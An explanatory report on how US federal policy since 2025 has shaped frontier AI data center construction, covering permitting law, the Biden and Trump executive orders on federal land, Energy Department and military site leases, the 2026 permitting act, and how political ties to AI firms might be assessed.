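# US Government Involvement in Frontier AI: Permitting, Industrial Policy and Political Ties

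## Who approves a data center in the United States

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2025 the US federal government has tried to speed the construction of data centers and the power plants that supply them, and has decided how much testing, reporting and export restriction the companies must accept. Over the same period, AI executives have given money to the president's political operation, advised his administration and visited the White House often.

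Industrial policy is government action to build up a chosen industry, whether through land, loans, tax breaks, equity stakes or trade rules. Safety-relevant policy is the rules and practices that affect whether anyone tests, reports on, secures or restrains powerful AI. Some measures are both. Limits on AI chip exports, for example, reduce chipmakers' sales and also affect which foreign companies can train large models.

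Permitting is the part of industrial policy that covers the approvals a project needs from public authorities before its owner may build or operate it. States, counties and cities make most of these decisions, and the federal government has less direct power over them than one might expect.

### Why power is the bottleneck

Companies train and run their models in data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers. The largest type, hyperscale, starts at about 5,000 servers, and some proposals are far larger. Project Bolt in Pennsylvania could put 18 buildings on 700 acres, at a projected cost of $15 billion. *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), the Congressional Research Service survey that describes the project, suggests that reliable electricity may be the main physical constraint on building more data centers, because a data center usually takes less time to build than the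 power plant it needs.

US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption. A 2024 Department of Energy study projected that they would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. Even the low end would probably require new power plants, which take a long time to connect to the grid. The median project that came online between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from its connection request to operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). In PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia and its largest-in-the-nation cluster of data centers, some projects waited more than eight years.

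These obstacles had not stopped the industry by the end of 2025. The Congressional Research Service noted that data centers had so far found enough power, but that the difficulty would be powering the next round of growth. Some developers have responded by planning on-site gas turbines, which they say is faster than waiting for a utility.

### What states decide and where federal approval comes in

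No federal agency licenses data centers as such. Cities and counties decide through zoning whether one may be built on a piece of land. Local water authorities and the states mainly determine whether there is water to cool it, as the Congressional Research Service discusses in *Data Centers and Water* (2026). The Federal Power Act leaves the siting of most power plants to the states. However, a nuclear plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a private dam needs one from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which also regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power.

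States also approve the routes of most transmission lines. FERC can approve some interstate lines that a state has blocked, but only inside areas that the Department of Energy has designated for the purpose. As of December 2025 the department had finalized no such areas, so FERC could not use this power.

Federal approval comes in at particular points:

- filling a wetland that the Clean Water Act covers
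- emitting air pollutants, where state agencies mostly issue the permits but federal law sets the requirements
- a federal decision that could affect protected species or historic sites
- the use of federal land, or of enough federal money
- building an interstate gas pipeline
- interstate transmission, where FERC regulates planning and rates but mostly not routes

Local consent has become harder to get. Polling in Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, and the outlet's reporters had followed fights in hundreds of towns. *Permitting the AI Buildout*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, lists local moratoria and zoning conditions among the things that can disrupt a project's schedule. President Trump ordered faster federal permitting for data centers in July 2025,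 but *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that developers would still need state air and water permits and local siting approval even if federal agencies carried out the order in full.

### How a NEPA review works

Complaints about federal permitting are usually about the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), although NEPA does not itself require anyone to get a permit. It requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act, but they can then go ahead even with a harmful project. The Supreme Court has said that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action."

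According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), the first step in federal environmental review is to determine whether there is a "major federal action." A federal agency's decision to issue a permit, lease land or fund construction can count. A private project with no federal permit, no federal land and little or no federal money does not go through this review.

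If there is such an action, the agency checks whether it falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency or Congress has determined normally has no significant environmental effect. An excluded action needs no further study unless something unusual about the site makes it necessary.

If no exclusion applies and the agency expects no significant effects, or does not know whether there will be any, it writes an environmental assessment. The law limits the assessment to one year and 75 pages, not counting appendices. The agency then either issues a "finding of no significant impact," which ends the review, or concludes that the effects could be significant.

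The agency must then prepare an environmental impact statement, the long document NEPA is known for. It covers the project's foreseeable effects and a reasonable range of alternatives. The agency should finish it within two years and keep it within a limit of 150 to 300 pages. The agency asks the public for comments, typically publishes a draft, and then issues a record of decision. The lead agency can extend the deadlines. Since 2023, a project's sponsor has been able to sue over a missed deadline, but in one of the first such cases, over a coal mine in Montana, a court ruled that the company had sued too early.

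For decades, opponents of a project could challenge its environmental review in federal district court, generally within six years, by arguing that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The judge decided only whether the agency had followed the procedure and looked hard enough at the consequences, not whether the project was a good idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains that the ordinary remedy for an inadequate review was to cancel the approval. The 2026 permitting act, which Trump signed on December 3, cuts the deadline to sue from six years to 150 days and leaves the approval in force while the agency corrects its study.

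These lawsuits are rare among all federal actions subject to NEPA but common among large energy projects. The federal government takes over 100,000 actions a year that are subject to NEPA. About 95% end in exclusions, 4% in assessments and 1% or less in impact statements, and opponents have historically sued over fewer than 1% of the total. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that went through full impact statements went to court. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 for the others, though some of that gap may exist because opponents challenged projects that would have been slow anyway. The Breakthrough Institute, which reviewed 387 appeals court decisions, found that agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects but that litigation still delayed those projects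 by 3.9 years on average. Joule Post reports both studies, neither of which measured data centers.

The courts had also grown more lenient before Congress acted. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the impact statement for an oil railway did not have to consider drilling or refining at either end of the line, and told judges to give agencies substantial deference. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo strongly critical of the new law, Bookbinder (2026) concedes that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over weak studies, because the agency would probably reach the same result the second time. Bookbinder puts more weight on the time a review gives local opponents to organize, which a faster process reduces.

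Big projects can also enter a program called FAST-41, named after a section of a 2015 transportation law. A lead agency sets one timetable for the environmental review and all the federal permits, and posts progress on a public website, the Permitting Dashboard. FAST-41 does not waive any permits or bind county boards. The July 2025 order directed the council that runs the program to bring in large data center projects. The Compute Law Blog says the program could save roughly 18 months, but that figure deserves some discount because it draws on the council's list of its own accomplishments.

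### A 300-megawatt campus on private land

A hypothetical AI campus draws 300 megawatts. At full power all year, it would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as 250,000 American homes. The developer owns the land, wants to build a gas plant on it, needs to fill a wetland to level the ground, and plans a new transmission line to the grid for extra supply. This example is realistic, as developers have announced on-site gas plants of 248 megawatts in Wyalusing, Pennsylvania, and 360 megawatts at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

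| What the developer needs | Who grants or decides it |
|---|---|
| Zoning, site plan and building permits | City or county |
| Water supply and sewer connection | Local water authority, under state water law |
| Siting approval for the gas plant | State, often with a local role |
| Air permit before construction (New Source Review) | State or local air agency, under federal rules |
| Air permit for operation (Title V) | State or local air agency |
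| Permits for stormwater and wastewater (Clean Water Act section 402) | State, or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) where the state has no delegated authority |
| Permit to fill the wetland (section 404) | US Army Corps of Engineers, except in certain waters in Michigan and New Jersey |
| Certificate that the discharge meets water quality rules (section 401) | Usually the state |
| NEPA review of the wetland permit | Army Corps |
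| Consultation on protected species (Endangered Species Act section 7) | Army Corps with the federal wildlife agencies |
| Consultation on historic sites (National Historic Preservation Act section 106) | Army Corps with the state historic preservation office |
| Route of the transmission line | State |
| Technical study of the grid connection | Transmission provider or local utility |
| Gas pipeline to the plant | State, or FERC if the line is part of the interstate system |

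Several requirements in this table apply only because of the wetland. The Corps permit is a federal action, so it triggers the NEPA review, the two consultations and the state water certificate. If the developer redraws the site plan to spare the wetland, none of these is required, provided that the pipeline and the transmission line need no federal permission of their own. (The general ban on harming protected species still applies.) The same is true if the wetland lies outside the Clean Water Act. A court ruling that narrowed the Act has let dozens of data centers avoid lengthy federal permits, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The ‘Time-Consuming’ Permits Dozens Of Data Centers Are Skipping*. For small fills, a developer can also use a nationwide general permit, a standing approval that removes the need for an individual application. According to the Compute Law Blog,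 this permit now explicitly names AI data centers.

Federal law requires air permits, but a state agency usually issues them, so there is no federal action and no NEPA review. Until recently this requirement barely affected most data centers. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025 and only 184 preconstruction air permits for them, most of which covered diesel engines for backup power. But a 300-megawatt gas plant that runs around the clock would very likely count as a major source of pollution. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* advises that until the EPA finalizes a rule it proposed in May 2026, a developer needs the major-source permit before any construction.

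The gas supply could still require federal approval. If the gas arrives through a new branch of an interstate pipeline, FERC must certify that branch, and its decision is subject to NEPA too. A branch that is part of an in-state pipeline system needs only state approval.

Opponents can also sue under laws other than NEPA. In Georgia, neighbors of one data center campus gave notice in May 2026 that they would sue under the Clean Water Act and state nuisance law over muddy runoff from more than 350 cleared acres. Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) describes that dispute and notes that many states have environmental review laws modeled on NEPA. California's law can apply even when a project qualifies for a federal exclusion.

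For this campus, the zoning vote seems most likely to stop the project, and the grid connection most likely to delay it. Federal permitting reform has little direct effect on either, though it can help with the wetland, an interstate pipeline, and power plants elsewhere that need federal approval.

### The same campus on federal land

If the developer instead builds on land that belongs to the Department of Energy or the Bureau of Land Management, it needs a lease or right-of-way from that agency. Granting one is a federal action, so NEPA review can cover the whole campus, not just the wetland, unless an exclusion applies. State air and water permits still apply, but county zoning mostly does not.

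Building on federal land adds federal review but may still be quicker, because the agency that writes the review answers to a president who wants the data center built, and the county board can no longer block the project simply by voting no. That is much of the appeal of the federal sites that the 2025 executive orders opened to AI developers.

Leasing federal land also requires officials to choose between companies, whereas a county planning office is supposed to approve any applicant that meets the code. An agency with one good site has to pick a tenant, and it also sets the rent and conditions. Loans, equity stakes and export licenses involve similar choices, or at least allow them. If political ties help a particular firm, they are most likely to do so in these decisions.

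### How political ties could shape policy, and how one would know

The least sinister explanation for a policy that favors the industry is shared belief. Officials and executives may both think the United States must build faster than China, in which case the officials would have adopted the same policy without any dinners or donations. Access, however, can sway even an entirely honest official, because an executive who talks to the president every few weeks can supply facts, complaints and draft language that critics and smaller rivals have no way to deliver.

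Money is the channel of influence that gets the most attention. A company or its founder might give to a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates directly) in the hope of a favor, or for fear of being the only firm that didn't give. An adviser who helps write AI policy may also own stakes in AI companies, and so have a financial interest in the policy without receiving a payment from anyone. The government may also depend on the firms. If the military relies on a company's model and has no good substitute, that company has leverage whether or not its executives like the president. A firm that depends on federal contracts, in turn, has reason to avoid criticizing the government.

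Several of these can operate at once, and they all predict that AI companies will do well. Telling them apart takes more specific evidence.

Evidence about timing is the easiest to collect, but also the easiest to overinterpret. Companies donate when they know a decision is coming, so a rule change would often follow a large donation, perhaps by only two weeks, even if the money had no effect. Timing is more useful for ruling out influence. If the agency had a draft with the same terms before the first donation or meeting, neither can explain those terms.

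Draft orders, emails, visitor logs, financial disclosures and ethics waivers are much stronger evidence of influence than a match between a company's wish list and the final policy. These documents can show who asked for what, and whether the text changed afterward. A match is weak evidence because trade groups ask for so much, and some of it would have happened anyway. The most revealing documents tend to surface years later, if at all, so their absence so far is only weak evidence against influence.

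The administration's campaign promises and its treatment of other industries also help show what it would have done without AI donations. The 2026 permitting act eases permitting for transmission lines, pipelines and public transit as well as data centers, so AI donations are a poor explanation for the act as a whole, though they might still explain a particular clause.

Finally, firms with political ties can be compared with firms without them. The July 2025 order covers data center projects above a certain size or cost, whoever owns them, so a donor who qualifies that way gets no advantage over a non-donor with a similar project. But a project can also qualify because it protects national security or because one of several cabinet secretaries designates it, and these routes give officials discretion. If officials chose mostly donors and passed over similar projects from other firms, that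 would suggest favoritism. This comparison can detect favors to a company, but it is nearly useless for detecting favors to the industry, because almost every large AI firm has courted the administration in some way and few are left for comparison.

Suppose the Department of Energy leases the hypothetical site to a company whose founder gave millions to the president's super PAC. If rivals who gave nothing won similar sites on similar terms in the same round, the donation explains little about the award. If the donor's bid was worse than a rival's and the file records a call from the White House the day before the award, the donation probably explains a lot. If the winner had given nothing but was the only bidder able to run a classified system the department needed, the better guess would be that the department chose the company because it depended on it.

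## Two executive orders on data centers and the federal land they opened

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both offered federal land to AI companies in 2025, and both wanted construction to start quickly. They differed mainly in what they required of the companies. Biden's Executive Order 14141, of January 14, attached conditions on clean power, security and the testing of AI models. Trump revoked it on July 23 with Executive Order 14318, which drops these conditions and is also meant to speed up federal permits for data centers on private land.

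### What Biden asked for in return

In his executive order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three suitable sites for frontier AI data centers by February 28, 2025, if possible. At these data centers, a company could develop a model roughly as good as the best of its time. The departments had to open a public competition by March 31 and name the winners by June 30. Agencies would try to issue all the federal construction permits by the end of 2025, so that the winners could start building by January 1, 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027. The Interior Department would meanwhile look for land for clean power plants.

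The schedule was ambitious, giving new clean plants less than three years to start running, compared with a median of about 4.5 years for US power projects.

When choosing between bidders, the departments had to consider whether each one planned to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices and sign a project labor agreement, a collective bargaining agreement that a builder reaches before hiring anyone. These labor standards were only part of a list of 16 considerations, so a bidder with a weak labor plan could still have won.

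The conditions on power, security and testing were stricter because Biden wanted them in the lease. A developer had to procure enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour, from plants that could deliver it there. That is much harder than matching the annual total, since a solar farm produces nothing at night. Nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar power counted as clean, as did gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

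Tenants had to follow technical security standards for their buildings, equipment and data. The standards also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would help choose the standards. The Defense Department had a year to write regulations protecting the computing hardware on its sites, and the Energy Department would then impose substantially the same rules as far as the law allowed.

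The testing condition required whoever owned or operated the data center to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Institute. The memorandum was to facilitate joint research and evaluations of the models that anyone developed, ran or stored at the site, in order to assess national security and other significant risks. The condition would have covered models that a tenant hosted but had not trained. It did not require models to pass any test, and it gave the Institute no power to stop a release.

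The two secretaries had a lot of discretion over these terms, because their departments had to require them only as far as their legal authority, national defense and the public interest allowed. The terms also applied only on federal sites, so a company that built on private land did not have to meet them.

Biden justified the plan partly by citing international competition, as Trump later would. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), he wrote that the plan would help the country lead in clean energy amid "strategic competition abroad" without imposing new costs on American families.

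### What Trump ordered instead

Trump revoked Biden's order in a single sentence and gave no reasons. Most of his own order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is about permitting.

The faster treatment goes to a "Qualifying Project." The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, together with "covered components," a broad category that takes in transmission lines, gas pipelines, power equipment, chips and networking gear. A project in either group can qualify in any of four ways:

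- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it

The 100-megawatt figure appears in both the definition of a data center project and the second route, so any data center that meets the definition should qualify automatically. The other routes matter mainly for components, such as a pipeline or a turbine factory, which may add little electric load of their own. Officials therefore have more discretion over whether suppliers qualify than over whether data centers do.

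Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions from full environmental study under NEPA that could help these projects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality would then coordinate new exclusions for actions that normally have no significant environmental effect. Agencies could justify the new exclusions on "any sufficient basis," which leaves fairly open what evidence they need.

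The rule on federal funding could matter more. Under NEPA, financial aid does not trigger a review if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it. Trump told agencies to presume they lack that control when federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. Under this presumption, a $7 billion federal loan for a $15 billion campus would probably not trigger a review, though a wetland permit for the same campus still could. Opponents could also argue in court that the agency had substantial control despite its minority share, and a judge would not have to accept the president's threshold.

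The order also uses FAST-41, the coordinated permitting program. Within 30 days after an agency refers a Qualifying Project, the program's director may list it on the public dashboard as a "transparency project." The director should then help eligible projects move quickly to full coverage. If a project doesn't meet the usual criteria for coverage, the program's council can look for another legal way to admit it.

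The Army Corps of Engineers had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act. Agencies were to hold a single consultation on how common construction activities would affect protected species over the next ten years, instead of a new one for each site. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to change its rules on air, water, toxic substances and cleanup to speed up projects, and to identify polluted former industrial land that developers could reuse.

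Trump's instructions on federal land were much shorter than Biden's. The Interior and Energy Departments would offer "appropriate authorizations" on sites they chose, after consulting industry, and would consult the Commerce Department about which sponsors should receive the authorizations. The Defense Department would lease land on its bases competitively when it saw a need. Trump set no minimum number of sites or deadline, and he did not require the Interior and Energy Departments to hold a competition.

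Trump published the order on the same day as the AI Action Plan, his administration's general policy document on AI. According to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), the Plan contains over 90 near-term federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The order turned much of the permitting advice under the infrastructure heading into instructions to agencies. The Plan still called for standards for high-security data centers and for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but the administration made neither a condition of getting federal land.

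### Which conditions disappeared

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | At least three each from Defense and Energy, if possible | No number |
| Schedule for the land | Winners by June 30, 2025; full operation by the end of 2027 | None |
| Choice of tenants | Public competition with 16 listed considerations | Competition required only on military land |
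| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | No condition; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment can qualify for faster treatment |
| Labor | Wages, apprenticeships and labor agreements considered in selection | None |
| Physical and model security | Standards for facilities, equipment and model weights | Only "security and force protection considerations" on military land |
| Safety evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
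| Investors | Tenants report their funding; officials can exclude investors on security grounds | None |
| Government use | Access to models for national security, at market terms or better | None |
| Chips | An appropriate share made in the United States, or a plan to get there | No condition; chip plants can qualify for faster treatment |
| Small firms | Plans to sell spare computing power to startups | None |
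| Costs | Tenant pays for reviews, grid upgrades, removal and fair market rent | None stated; Commerce to arrange financial support |

The text of Trump's order contains none of Biden's lease conditions, but it keeps his permitting measures: new categorical exclusions, outreach to developers about FAST-41, and a review of the Corps's nationwide permits. Biden limited the exclusions largely to federal sites, whereas Trump extended them to Qualifying Projects anywhere.

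But the order does not prevent an agency from negotiating similar conditions, so the leases are a better guide than the order to what the government gave away.

### The Energy Department's sites

The Energy Department was already behind Biden's schedule when Trump revoked the order. It published its list of 16 possible sites on April 3, 2025, three days after it should have opened the competition. *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* cited two of Trump's earlier orders as the department's authority, although Biden's was still in force. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project." The department still kept Biden's target date. Cohen (2025) reported that it hoped companies would start construction that year and have data centers running by the end of 2027.

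In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of the sites to go first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Its announcement, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, said the department might choose partners by the end of the year. The requests for proposals came out between early September and October 31, and the last deadline, for Paducah, was January 30, 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*.

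The solicitations restored some of the lost conditions in a weaker form. Each required new sources of power, either as part of the project or through a partnership with a generator, according to Mondaq's copy of the same article. The department preferred innovative technologies such as nuclear and geothermal but did not require clean power. Tenants at Idaho would have to fund everything themselves, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. Applicants there could also discuss supplying the department with computing power, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). This was a much weaker version of a condition in Biden's order, which would have committed tenants to give the government access to models.

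The results by fall 2026 were uneven.

**Idaho.** The department had identified about 44,000 acres for development, though Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* lists the available area as up to 100,000 acres. Applications closed in November 2025. The department does not appear to have announced a developer.

**Oak Ridge.** The department offered two parcels, one including part of the site where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. It received proposals but turned them down for the time being. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reports that a department spokesman said it would concentrate on completing leases in Ohio and Kentucky, and gave no other reason. Both counties around Oak Ridge had adopted two-year moratoria on data centers, but these don't apply inside the city, so they explain the decision at most in part.

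**Savannah River.** In July 2026 the department's nuclear security agency chose Amentum, an engineering contractor with decades of government work, to negotiate a phased lease. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data center with 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). It would run on natural gas at first and advanced nuclear power later.

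**Paducah.** The same month, the department announced that the investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at a former uranium enrichment plant. NextEra, a power company, would build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. Private investment would exceed $100 billion. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the expected completion date, four years after the original target for bringing data centers online. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power supply agreement.

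The largest project is at the Portsmouth site in Ohio, which was not among the first four sites. In March 2026 SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, announced a 10-gigawatt campus there, at another former enrichment plant, with more than 9 gigawatts of new gas generation. OpenAI agreed in August to lease about 8 gigawatts for 20 years and expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028. It is unclear how much of the campus will be on federal land, at least at first. SB Energy's permit applications describe data centers and power plants on a little over 1,000 acres of private property nearby (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The federal site is still being cleaned of radioactive and other contamination.

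The administration still presents Portsmouth as a policy success. *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (Steffen, 2026) reports that an assistant energy secretary visited Cincinnati in October to promote what could be the world's largest data center. SB Energy had planned to begin construction that month. No data center appears to be running yet at any of the five sites.

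The department has not announced any condition on model security or testing. Its release on Paducah covers jobs, electricity prices, cleanup and the race to lead in AI, but not who may train models there or how the tenant must protect them. This suggests that the department may not impose such conditions, but security terms often appear only in the lease, and in late August the department had not yet signed the leases for Paducah or Portsmouth.

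There is also little evidence so far that political ties decided who got the land. Brookfield, NextEra and Amentum build or finance infrastructure, and the department chose at least the first two after an open request for offers. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said he had "personally advocated" with Wright for the Paducah project. That shows he had access to Wright, but members of Congress routinely lobby for investment in their states, and Barr did not describe pushing for one bidder over another. The losing bids and the department's scoring would be far more informative. Portsmouth deserves a closer look because the department did not include it in the 2025 solicitations, though it may have run a separate process later.

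### Public land in Nevada and military bases

The Interior Department has moved more slowly. On June 26, 2026, its Bureau of Land Management approved a 167-megawatt data center outside Boulder City, Nevada. It was the first AI data center approved directly on public land, according to *Data center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026), an article by the Center for Western Priorities, an advocacy group that opposes the policy. The developer, Townsite Solar 2, already had permission to build a solar and battery project there, and the bureau amended that permission to allow a data center. The bureau's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* describes the approval as consistent with Trump's order.

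The approval surprised Boulder City officials. A city spokeswoman told Cowboy State Daily that the city had been separately considering the same company's proposal for a data center on about 88.5 acres of city land (*Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers*, 2026). The Center for Western Priorities gives the same acreage for the federal site, so one of the two accounts may have confused the plots. Federal land can thus give a developer a second option while a local government is still deciding, which is valuable when so many towns are rejecting data centers.

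The military has offered more land than the Interior Department has. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease parcels at five bases for up to 50 years, and it later offered space for up to 12 data centers at three bases in Alaska. In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations, one over about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the other over about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* describes all of these as still at the offer or negotiation stage.

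The fences and guards at a military base help protect frontier AI servers from physical theft, but they do little against a hacker or a dishonest employee who copies the model weights over a network. Biden's order therefore also covered cyber and supply-chain security.

### What changed in water and air permitting

The Army Corps has done at least part of what Trump asked for on water permitting by naming AI data centers in its nationwide permit for small fills.

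The EPA began in December 2025 by opening a web page that collects Clean Air Act guidance for data centers. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025) describes the page as an effort to speed approvals. Unlike the web page, the agency's May 2026 proposal on building before getting an air permit would change the law.

The EPA's guidance of July 16, 2026 was more contentious. It concerns "islanded" power plants, which supply a data center directly and have no connection to the public grid. EPA (2026) concludes that the Acid Rain Program, the part of the Clean Air Act that caps sulfur dioxide from power plants, does not apply to them. The agency reasons that the program covers plants that sell electricity or must report to the Energy Department as generating units, and that islanded plants do neither. The program may apply if the owner later connects the plant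 to the grid.

The exemption saves developers less than the headlines suggested. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) notes that an islanded plant still needs a preconstruction air permit and must meet federal emission standards, and that state rules may differ. The EPA also issued the memo without public notice and comment, which makes it easier to challenge in court and easier for a later administration to reverse. Because natural gas contains very little sulfur, the exemption probably spares a gas plant more monitoring and paperwork than pollution control, though the same would not be true of a coal plant.

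Critics worry more broadly that the exemptions will add up. Experts told Grist, for *The rush to power data centers is weakening the Clean Air Act*, that the memo was part of a wider effort to loosen rules for data centers. *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, discusses the memo's legal basis, which it says includes definitions from the 1990 edition of an Energy Department reporting form. The EPA's only example was a 500-megawatt gas plant meant to serve a data center, so there is little doubt that the agency had data centers in mind.

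However, the EPA has not given developers everything they might want. Its recent turbine rule created a category for temporary turbines, which can run for less than 24 months. The law firm Clark Hill notes that operators may not replace one temporary turbine with another to avoid the permit requirement. Portable turbines at data centers now need air permits too, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't says Musk's gas turbine generators for xAI aren't exempt*. Elon Musk's xAI had used such turbines while it waited for a substation. Musk was one of Trump's largest donors in the 2024 campaign, so this single case is some evidence that donors do not always get the rules that would suit their companies.

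Private lawsuits may limit what the agencies can achieve. In July 2026 three advocacy groups gave notice that they would sue over two data center campuses in San Antonio with two gas plants and 151 backup diesel generators. They allege that the developers split the equipment among several minor permits to avoid the stricter review for a major source. If a court agrees, other campuses with their own gas plants could be open to the same challenge. But the federal government can join such cases on the developer's side. WilmerHale reports that the government recently asked a court to dismiss one citizen suit as a threat to national and energy security.

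### Were the conditions worth keeping?

The best argument for dropping Biden's conditions is that developers could avoid them by building on private land, so demanding leases might have left the government with empty sites and no influence over developers. Every extra term also takes time to negotiate. If the United States is in a close race with China, as both administrations believed, a year's delay could matter more than anything in the leases.

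This argument is strongest for clean power. Developers at Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River all plan to start with gas or rely on it heavily, and without carbon capture these plants would not have met Biden's terms. Waiting for new reactors or for enough storage to match demand every hour would probably have taken years longer. Removing the clean power requirement therefore changed what developers plan to build and raised expected emissions. Trump had campaigned on expanding fossil fuels, and his administration cut back support for clean energy in many industries, so AI companies' donations are not needed to explain why it dropped the requirement.

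The case for speed is much weaker as a reason to drop the security and testing terms. An agreement with the AI Safety Institute is quick to sign, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed one voluntarily in August 2024. Strong protection for model weights costs more, but competition with China is a reason to require it, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. Trump could have removed the clean-power term and kept these two, and the case for speed would have been nearly as good.

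The case for keeping the security and testing requirements is that federal land was one of the few places where officials could have imposed them without a new law. Congress had not required frontier developers to submit their models for testing, and without a statute agencies mostly have to ask developers to cooperate. But the government can set terms when it leases its land, and it owned large sites that AI companies wanted, with transmission lines and water, beyond the reach of most county zoning.

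The value of this leverage depends on how much developers need the federal land. A testing clause in the Ohio lease would have covered a large share of OpenAI's computing power if the company had to place most of its 8 gigawatts on the federal site. But SB Energy could decline the clause and lose relatively little if it can put the same buildings on private parcels next door. Based on the permit filings, that appears possible, at least for the early buildings. This makes the lost opportunity smaller, though developers might well have accepted a testing agreement anyway because it would have been a small burden.

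The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects the bargain altogether. In *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*, it argues that AI has shown no clear public benefit that would justify handing public land to private technology firms. On this view, Biden's order was also a mistake. But a company kept off federal land could still build on private land, where it would owe the government neither rent nor testing.

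Dropping the conditions has not produced fast construction either. More than a year after Trump's order, the department was still working on its main leases, and Paducah's completion date was 2031. Biden's terms might have added further delay, but contaminated soil, power supply and the leasing process were enough to push the projects past the 2027 target without them. The department could still add security and testing terms to any lease it has not signed, and a tenant already waiting years for power would lose very little time by agreeing to them.

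## The 2026 permitting act

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, shortens the time that opponents have to sue and stops judges from canceling permits. An executive order can speed up an agency's work, but it cannot make either of these changes. The act rewrites much of NEPA, parts of the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, and federal rules on planning transmission lines. It covers pipelines, mines and dams as well as data centers, and helps data centers mostly by making it easier to supply them with power.

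### How the bill passed

In December 2025 the House voted 221 to 196 for the SPEED Act, short for Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development. The bill would have narrowed NEPA reviews and restricted lawsuits over them, but it did little for transmission lines. Senate Democrats wanted new lines in return for accepting weaker environmental review, and Republicans needed some Democratic votes because ending a filibuster takes 60.

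Four senators wrote the version that became law: Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah, and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. They introduced it on September 30, 2026 and revised it in early November. The Senate substitute, as the revised text is known, replaced the contents of an unrelated House bill about taxing damages for sexual abuse. (That tax provision is still there, as the last division of an infrastructure law.)

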